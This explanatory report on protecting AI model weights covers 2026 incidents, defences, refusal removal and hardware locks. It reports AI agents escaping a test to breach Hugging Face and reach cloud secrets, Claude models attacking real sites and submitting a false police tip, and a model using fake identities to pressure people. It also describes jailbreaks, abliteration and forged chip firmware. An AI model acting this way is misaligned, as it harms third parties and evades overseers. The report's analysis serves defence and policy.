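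By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and had obtained credentials for the service that manages its cloud secrets. Such services store passwords and keys, so the agents had at least come closer to the kind of key that protects model weights. OpenAI's unreleased weights would have been worth stealing. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or its products. In its summary, it reports no theft of weights but does not expressly rule one out, or say what the secrets would have given access to. The agents' published reasoning is about passing the test rather than copying a model.

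Afterwards, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the other available copies and began changing their encryption keys. SiliconANGLE reports that the company put particular emphasis on encrypting the weights of its later model, Astra. Stronger encryption helps only if an intruder with administrator access can't get the key.

The agents were on the internet again by 8 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to them came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. In those 11 days, a thief could have copied a whole model if there were no limit on outgoing data. Even at one megabit per second, a thief could have copied 119 gigabytes, or 7.6 percent of a file the size of Kimi K3. That is just below the tenth of a file that RAND advises defenders to treat as its effective size.

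OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken over the package service. It rebuilt the service without the known faults and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents could find new faults and were online again the next day.

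### Claude's actions on real systems

Anthropic also found that its models had attacked real systems during hacking tests, though they had not broken out of their test environments. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

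Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to its exercise and did not hide what it had done. In some cases, it tried to stop. The configuration error does not fully explain the actions, though. When researchers edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater risk of harm but attacked anyway.

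Meta disclosed a similar case in August. According to a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office (2026), a model Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system. An outside testing company had made a configuration error that let the model reach the internet.

In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". These cases involved outside websites, not the systems that hold Claude's weights, but they are further evidence that a developer can take weeks to notice what its models are doing.

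Models can also get around software defences by deceiving people. The news report from Rep. Lieu's office describes an AISI finding that Mythos created fake online identities and used them to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project. If such a change reached a program that a developer runs near its weights, the attacker would not need to find a fault.

### Early access and faster repair

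Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders before considering a general release. Under Project Glasswing, which started in April, the company worked with organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation to secure widely used software. In August it made the successor model, Mythos 5, available in its Claude Security product and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

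Patching has not kept up with the discovery of flaws. In April, more than 99 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, according to daily.dev. In July, Anthropic wrote that the people who check reports and prepare patches were struggling with the volume. Patches also protect only the machines where they are installed. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI adapted a published attack on a known Linux flaw to the machine they were running on. RAND's lowest security level gives companies about two weeks to install updates, which looks slow against attackers who can do this.

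Models also help defenders detect intruders and work out what they did. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and connections between several alerts revealed the break-in. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack code. Instead, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models' hacking abilities. The programme helps organisations that join before an attack, but those that apply during one may have to wait.

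OpenAI now uses automated monitors to check its models' written reasoning during tests, which it had not done for the evaluations in the incident. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved these monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do less well against unfamiliar behaviour. They also can't check the reasoning of a model that an outside attacker is running.

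Anthropic has built a similar system. When it detects a model trying to escape a test, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Machine-checked proofs

Testing can reveal faults but can rarely show that none remain. A program that reads only 32 bytes has 2<sup>256</sup> possible inputs, far too many to try. A mathematical proof can cover all of them. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. The proof then shows, step by step, that the code meets the specification, and a separate program, the checker, verifies each step. If the checker is sound, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

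Such proofs have usually taken experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing faults it had found. The announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), gives the example of a library for RISC-V, an open chip design. Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

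Attackers can often exploit memory errors, which occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for it. Such a proof would rule out crashes from these errors under the stated conditions, however clever the attacker. It would not cover longer inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or other kinds of mistake. The following table shows how a broader proof, that a program never makes a memory error, would apply to problems from the 2026 incidents and the attacks on hardware.

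| Problem | Would a proof against memory errors prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A Hugging Face server returned data from a neighbouring part of its memory | Yes, if the proof covered that code |
| OpenAI's package service issued an administrator credential in response to an invalid signature | No, because the program made a wrong decision without a memory error |
| Users' logins became public | No |
| A circuit board makes a memory module ignore new data | No, because the proof assumes that the hardware works |
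| Fake identities pressure people into accepting malicious code | No, unless the change causes a memory error and someone checks the proof again |

A different proof, that only an administrator can obtain an administrator's credential, could have caught the fault in the package service. But someone has to think of that requirement and state it correctly, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong specification. Proofs about code also don't normally cover side channels, such as a chip's power use.

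Proofs are most practical for small programs that rarely change. Some of the most important code around weights is like this, including cryptographic libraries, the keyserver and the program that loads the weights. Proving an entire research environment secure would be much harder, because researchers change it every day and would have to update the proofs each time.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

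A defender has to close every way into a system because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a system has 20 exploitable faults and a defender using an AI model has a 90 percent chance of finding and repairing each. The chance of repairing all 20 is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 percent. With a better model that raises the chance for each fault to 99 percent, the chance of repairing all 20 rises to 82 percent. The defender could do about as well with the first model by shrinking the system until it had only two faults, since 0.9<sup>2</sup> is 81 percent.

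Attackers can also exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it. Hugging Face expects autonomous attacks to make long, broad campaigns cheaper. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) predicts that defenders will need time to find and build suitable AI tools, while criminals and states are already developing theirs.

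The argument for defence is that once a developer fixes a vulnerability, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the update. Developers can also look for vulnerabilities before releasing the software, and they have the source code. Having the source code may be less of an advantage than it seems, since OpenAI points out that its models got into real systems without it.

According to daily.dev, Anthropic holds that attackers may benefit more during the transition, but defenders will benefit more in the long run. This is plausible if AI finds old faults faster than companies write new ones. But companies also use AI to write far more software, and if nobody checks the new code as carefully, the faults may never run out. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that speakers at the security conference in August urged organisations to invest in defences that work without waiting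 for a person. Detecting and responding to attacks at machine speed would help even if some faults always remain.

A long-run advantage for defenders helps less with weights than with most systems, because a developer can't take back weights that someone has copied, whereas a bank can restore its accounts and repair the fault after an attack. A single theft during the transition could therefore matter long after defenders have caught up.

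### The developer's advantage over an ordinary firm

A frontier developer can search its own systems for faults with a model that outsiders don't have yet, and its staff can turn off the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's investigators. It has the computing power to repeat the search whenever its software changes. It can also keep the weights on a few machines that run very little software, so there are fewer faults to find. An ordinary firm depends on large amounts of software from other companies, has to wait for those companies to fix it, and often can't shut down a vulnerable system without stopping its business.

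Yet OpenAI had most of these advantages in July and still overlooked warnings for weeks. Its best models were also the intruders, and were already inside the network because the company was testing them there. A developer has to give researchers and models enough freedom to work, which makes its research environment hard to lock down. The developer is also a more attractive target than most firms. Its lead over outsiders may be short, since OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

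The advantage therefore depends on how a developer uses the time before others catch up. If it uses each new model to search its own systems for faults before giving that model much freedom, it can repair many of those that a later attacker would find. Weights that run on a customer's servers do not automatically get this benefit, because the customer has to install the updates and detect intruders, often without access to the developer's strongest model.

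## What someone can do with a copied model

A thief who gets the weights past all these defences can run the model without its developer. A leaked password stops working once its owner changes it, because a server checks the password at every login. A copied model needs no such check, so unless the chips it runs on block unlicensed models, it works for as long as someone keeps it, and its holder can make more copies. Few thefts of weights are on public record, so the best evidence of what a thief could do comes from open-weight models, whose users hold the weights legally.

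### Safeguards that stay on the server

A developer controls a closed model mostly through the software and staff around it, and a thief copies neither.

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | In a thief's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Absent |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse across many requests | Absent, because the developer never sees the requests |
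| Account bans | The developer shuts out people who misuse the model | Absent, because there is no account |
| Limited controls | Users can send text but can't change the model's weights | Absent |
| Later fixes | The developer corrects weaknesses after release | New fixes don't reach the copy |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Impossible |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | Present, but removable |

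AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the same losses for models whose developers publish the weights, and calls them permanent. Developers need to be able to fix their safeguards because they expect people to find ways around them. Anthropic, for example, invites outside researchers to report methods that get past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. A developer can then improve the filter for everyone who uses its service, but this doesn't affect a stolen copy, which runs without the filter.

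These safeguards can make a large difference. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen describe Anthropic's Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. If most of those safeguards are separate programs, someone who stole the weights of the public model, Fable 5, would have something close to Mythos.

Monitoring also deters people it never catches, because an attacker who uses a hosted model reveals targets and methods to a company that can keep records. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents until June 2026, when the open-weight model GLM-5.2 gave them a capable alternative they could run privately. A stolen frontier model would offer the same privacy and be more capable.

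### Removing the refusals

Trained refusals are the only safeguard in the table that a thief copies along with the weights. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, also refuses when someone openly asks it to attack a critical system. Its Chinese developer Z.ai launched it on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two more weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested those safeguards for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

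*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) tested three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals, running each 50 times in a simulated world. The model complied 64 percent of the time when told that it was taking part in a security exercise, and 92 percent of the time when the beginning of its reasoning was written for it, as though it had already decided to help. It always complied after its weights were edited to remove the refusals, a technique called abliteration. The security exercise story failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, and Anthropic's service doesn't allow the other two approaches.

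Abliteration cut the share of clearly harmful requests that GLM-5.3 refused from more than 90 percent to between 2 and 12 percent. The model's score on science questions did not fall. The process took about 2,200 hours of computing on one chip, which costs roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200.

Vonk points out that Anthropic profits from the conclusion that closed models are safer, since GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Third parties posted modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) links to an altered copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Its publisher reports that it refused none of the requests in a standard test of harmful tasks. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight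 models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the request was repeated a few times.

Further training also removes refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) report the effects of training on harmful examples, and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the effects of training on harmless ones. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on the company's open-weight model gpt-oss.

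| Experiment | Data for the further training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *RefusalGuard* | Ten harmful examples | The small model Gemma-2-2B refused less than 30 percent of attacks |
| *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* | Harmful examples | In five models, the chance of an answer opening with a refusal fell from 52–92 percent to 3–7 percent |
| *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* | Harmless instructions and answers | With two common datasets, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage points |
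| Wallace and colleagues | Unsafe requests, with a reward for complying | Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero |

Most surprisingly, even harmless training data weakened refusals. One such dataset, Alpaca, did so in all 21 attempts on seven chat models, although the researchers trained only a small add-on to each model. Retraining all the weights weakened refusals further, and the resulting models complied with 41 to 84 percent of harmful requests. The one model in the study that uses only part of its weights at a time, as Kimi K3 does, was less affected and complied with 11 to 22 percent. The paper found that its models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally but no longer acted on the distinction.

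*RefusalGuard* and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* each propose a defence that works during further training. The second paper's defence restores 63 to 83 percent of the lost tendency to refuse. Both can help a company that lets customers adapt its models, but a thief controls the training and can leave the defences out.

### Safety built into the weights

If a thief can remove refusals, a developer might instead try to make sure the model is not dangerous without them. OpenAI checked this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acted as an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build one from scratch. They removed the refusals and trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

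The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others, and did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory protocols. The hacking version barely improved, and it never completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most of its failures came from poor planning and misuse of tools rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded neither version reached its "High" risk level.

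This is a sound way to judge a release because it tests what an attacker could turn the model into, not just the version the developer released. But the result was reassuring mostly because the model's ability was limited. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued, and models have since become far better at hacking.

OpenAI had also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biological material from the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The halving made little difference, since OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without it, performed about as well as gpt-oss on biology once the researchers had removed both models' refusals. Half of a large collection may still contain most of its facts, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of removing a subject completely.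 Wallace and colleagues also cite *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which presents filtering training data as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's further training and adjusts the weights so that such training achieves less. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that models with these protections were still vulnerable to abliteration and to someone writing the start of the model's answer. Neither attack has to teach the model anything, because the harmful knowledge is still in the weights. The paper proposes including abliteration in the simulated attacks, which made both abliteration and further training less successful but did not remove the knowledge.

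In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to limit the cyberattack ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model, by removing cyberattack material from its training text and practice tasks while keeping general programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
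|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the new hacking ability must therefore have come from material that Moonshot kept, probably its general training in programming, which a company can hardly remove without ruining the product.

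Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). By its own figures it succeeded, because the released version did not overtake DeepSeek's model, as the full version would have.

Someone with the weights could try to restore the missing skills. Wallace and colleagues gained little from this with gpt-oss, but Z.ai has done much better with a newer model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 through further training alone. The training included practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Few thieves other than states and rival developers have an AI laboratory's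 staff and computers.

### Chips, memory and money

Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' sizes, so Kimi K3 serves here as a stand-in for a stolen frontier model. Its weights, stored at low precision, take up 1.56 terabytes and must be in fast memory for the model to answer quickly. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone need 12 chips. Servers usually hold eight chips, so the realistic minimum is two servers, or 16 chips. GLM-5.2 is smaller and, according to Saxe, runs on eight.

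Anthropic's figures for abliteration imply a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, sixteen chips would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 for a year of continuous use. RAND's attacker budgets are for stealing the model, not running it, but they give a sense of scale. An amateur's $1,000 would pay for 31 hours, a lone professional's $10,000 for 13 days, and a criminal syndicate's $1 million for three and a half years.

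The same chips can serve many users at once, because they can read the weights from memory once and use them for several requests. Arithmetic speed then becomes the limit. A model does about two operations per active weight for each token, so Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token. The following estimates assume that a chip performs 300 trillion useful operations a second, roughly a third of an H200's maximum. They leave out the work of reading long inputs, which could multiply the total computation.

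| Use of a model the size of Kimi K3 | Chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group | 16 | $32 an hour |
| 700 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second | About 25 | $50 an hour |
| A million people, each receiving ten words a second | About 9,000 | $160 million a year |

About 700 agents took part in OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face. A criminal group could afford to run that many even if the real cost were ten times the estimate. A popular chatbot based on stolen weights would need thousands of chips and paying customers, which would make it hard to hide from the model's owner. Computing costs therefore prevent most amateurs from running a stolen model for long and almost everyone from running one for mass use, but they don't stop the attackers a developer worries about most.

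Smaller models cost much less to run. jyn estimates that the hardware to run GLM-5.3-Flash costs $5,000 to $15,000. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A cloud company could in principle notice that a customer is running a stolen model, but a thief could use confidential computing to hide the copy.

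The United States has tightened control over rented chips for a different reason. Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, without importing them. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could hinder a Chinese company that wanted to serve a stolen model to millions of people or train it much further. It would do little against a group that rents 16 chips through a front company, and it doesn't cover criminals elsewhere.

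### Known leaks and thefts

Both leaks RAND cited began with people who had permission to use the weights. In February 2023 Meta started giving its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

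In October 2022, intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. Its image-generation models soon circulated online.

None of these models could plan a cyberattack, so the leaks did limited harm. They confirm that copies spread quickly and that a customer's staff can be as great a risk as a hacker. They are weak evidence of how often states steal weights, because a spy who wants to use a model in secret has no reason to publish it.

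### Using one model to steal the next

A stolen model that is good at breaking into computers can help the thief steal the developer's next model. The thief can remove the stolen model's refusals, then use it to find flaws in the developer's software, adapt published attacks or write messages that trick the staff. The developer may forbid these uses on its own service, but it can't see or stop them on a stolen copy.

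Open-weight models can already do part of this work. Vonk reports that one of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown faults and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known fault in Chrome into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40.

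An attacker could plausibly get into an AI company through an employee's browser, but would still be far from the weights. OpenAI's agents got further in July 2026, reaching credentials for the company's cloud secrets, but unlike an outside thief, they had started inside its network. A model also can't carry an encrypted drive out of a guarded building or raise a hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data.

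The developer has the advantage of searching its systems with a newer model only if the thief stole an older one. A thief who copies an unreleased model gets the same ability to find faults as the developer, at the same time and with no restrictions. The thief could also use the model on problems the developer has put off limits, including the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found with unreleased models and have kept secret.

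The cycle would continue only if each theft succeeded before the previous copy became outdated, and a developer that discovers the first theft can change its keys and rebuild its systems. Anyone can also use open-weight models to attack a developer, so the extra danger from a theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than those.

### A lead of a few months

By most measurements, the best open-weight models are less than seven months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's overall score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, made a similar comparison for hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran their own hacking tests.

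| Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 3 | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo | Overall | 6 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Barry |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also estimates a gap of about four months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

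With a gap this short, stealing weights looks like a poor investment. A state could spend millions on an operation that might fail and cause a diplomatic crisis, or wait a few months and download an equivalent model for free. The theft could even take longer than the wait, since copying out 2 terabytes of weights at one megabit per second takes 185 days, twice the lag Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On this view, dangerous abilities will spread whatever developers do, so society should invest in resilience by repairing software, detecting intrusions and preparing for biological threats. These measures help against stolen, open and misused models alike. Wallace and colleagues also called for broader investment in resilience when they published their tests of gpt-oss.

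In the autumn of 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Claude Mythos had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities, its weights had been available for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. A leak would have brought more attacks sooner, but not a new kind of danger. An attack also takes several steps. For example, an attacker with a web page that exploits a browser must still get people to visit it.

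Soon after Lambert wrote this, developers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits being nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word. Lambert now expects an expensive period in which the industry changes how it works with software. So far the damage has mostly affected companies that run large digital services, not public infrastructure.

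A lag of a few months can still matter a lot when abilities change this fast. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Vonk reports that CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on a combined measure, yet it solved only 9.4 percent of the tasks in ExploitGym, where the best American result was 44.4 percent.

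Defenders can also use such a period. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from April, and that the organisations with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. A thief who had the weights in April could have looked for the same vulnerabilities when developers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of those the model had found. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Resilience depends partly on weight security, because repairs take months and a theft would shorten the time available.

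The measured gap also leaves out the stronger models that leading companies haven't released, because Raschka compares only models that people can already use. If a company's internal model were three months ahead of its public ones, stealing it would put the thief about six months ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open-weight developers may also decide not to catch up in every area. Moonshot deliberately published a model that is worse at hacking than one it could have built, and the new chip rule may slow the development of its later models. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the time between Moonshot's major releases could double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. The better such restraints work, the longer a stolen model stays ahead of open-weight models and the more it is worth stealing.

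A public release gives defenders the model at the same time as attackers. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, for example, hospitals, banks and software companies could use it to find security flaws in their own systems. After a secret theft, only the thief has the unrestricted version, and defenders may not know they need to find such flaws and fix them quickly.

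## Locks built into deployed weights and chips

A developer's filters, monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a copy of the model running elsewhere. To control such a copy, the developer has to build controls into the weights or the chips that run them. Several companies already ship encrypted weights that only attested hardware can decrypt. Chips that enforce licences are mostly still proposals. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is still far too slow for large models.

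| Design | Who holds the key | What the system checks | Likeliest way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights and attested hardware | A key-release service that follows the developer's rules | The chips' identity and software, before it sends the key | Hardware attack by the host |
| Chips that enforce licences | Each chip has its own key, and whoever sets the rules signs the licences and firmware | Licences, firmware signatures and signs of tampering | Hardware attack by the owner, or pressure on the people who sign |
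| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | The developer | Nothing on the host's machine | Stealing the key from the developer through software or people |

### Encrypted weights on a customer's server

In the design that NVIDIA publishes for model developers, the developer encrypts the weights and specifies which software may run them. The customer starts that software in a confidential virtual machine on its own server. A key-release service sends the key only if the attestations from the processor and the GPUs match what the developer approved. The software then decrypts the weights in protected memory. The developer never sees the customer's prompts or the model's answers.

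This privacy attracts customers with sensitive data, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring requests for misuse. The developer can still enforce filters by making them part of the approved software, because the service won't send the key to a version without them.

Google offers its model Gemini 2.5 Flash in this form. The customer buys a Dell server with eight H200 chips, and a Google technician installs the software. If the server loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the connection returns. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on newer Dell servers and said SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to customers' premises too. The speech company ElevenLabs runs its models on customers' servers with software from the security firm Fortanix.

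Fortanix promises that "No admin, cloud operator, or privileged insider can access the weights." The cloud company Cirrascale offers Gemini on hardware that Google doesn't own. According to *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, Cirrascale's chief executive promises that the model is erased when the server is unplugged, because the weights are held only in volatile memory.

These promises are much more convincing against an administrator with software tools than against a host who opens the server. Attestation identifies the chips and their software, but it can miss a circuit board under a memory module, as the DDRop attack showed. Keys could therefore be released to tampered hardware, although Fortanix writes that this never happens. Google's certified server has DDR5 memory and relies on Intel's attestation service, and researchers have extracted Intel attestation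 keys from other servers with DDR5. Losing the weights at power-off doesn't prevent these attacks, because they work while the server is running.

An attacker could also get in through software or people. NVIDIA's threat model excludes faults in the program that runs the AI model and a compromised administrator at the key-release service. An attacker who broke the cryptography could forge an attestation and request the key from that service.

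Cirrascale (2026) also offers Gemini on servers with no outside connection, for customers with strict rules about their data. Because these servers are offline, Google can't remotely stop a model run by a customer it later distrusts.

The design also works only on chips that support confidential computing. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support it in April 2026. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's chips and NVIDIA's, so a thief can target whichever has the weakest protection.

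### Chips that need a licence

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor all data and instructions going in and out. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

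The guarantee processor could encrypt weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. It could also require an unexpired licence for any computation above a set size. This might hinder even a thief who already has unencrypted weights, since the chips would not run a large model without a licence. But the thief could get a licence for a harmless purpose and use it to run the stolen model, unless the chip also checked which model it was running.

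Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules. It could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states that vote on changes. The guarantee processor would block the chip unless it installed an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. This would let the rule-makers close loopholes quickly, but anyone who controlled the updates could stop every chip by withholding them. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it. They also keep the self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely.

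The owner has the chip and plenty of time, so the enclosure has to withstand attacks even by a state. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both retrofitting existing chips and building the parts into new ones.

Licences have no effect on chips already sold without locks. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If each had as much memory as an H200, together they could run about 28,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. Compulsory licences would therefore do little to limit the use of stolen or published weights for years, until most of the older chips had worn out or become too slow.

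The US Congress is considering a simpler measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. One option is for a trusted server to send the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

The semiconductor industry's association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill also accepts periodic inspections,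 which smugglers can prepare for if they know the date.

A ping shows a chip's rough location but not which model it is running. The ping also depends on a signing key inside the chip, so someone who extracted that key could answer pings from a permitted country while the chip ran somewhere else.

### A chip key that nobody can replace

Licences and attestation both depend on firmware, the basic software a chip loads when it starts. Suppose a company sells an AI chip in 2026 with a small start-up program and a 256-bit elliptic-curve public key permanently fixed in the silicon. Each time the chip starts, the program uses the key to check the maker's signature on the firmware and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The licence checks and attestation software run afterwards.

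The public key is not secret, so if the rumours about 256-bit curves are right, an attacker could compute the matching private key from it for perhaps $100 million. But the private key works on every chip of the same type, so if the maker had sold 500,000 of them, the attack would cost $200 per chip. The attacker could also spend years on it, because the key never changes.

The attacker could use the private key to sign new firmware, and the chip would accept it as the maker's. This firmware could treat every licence as valid, give a false location or copy decrypted weights out of protected memory. If the firmware also prepares the chip's attestations, it could report the fingerprint of the official version, and a developer's key-release service would send it the keys to other models.

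A software update would not solve the problem, because updates can't change the start-up program or its key. The maker could release firmware that checks all later software with post-quantum signatures, but the attacker would install forged firmware instead. Many chips reject firmware with an old version number, but the attacker can give the forgery a higher number. The maker can't disable the key either, because the chip would not start without it.

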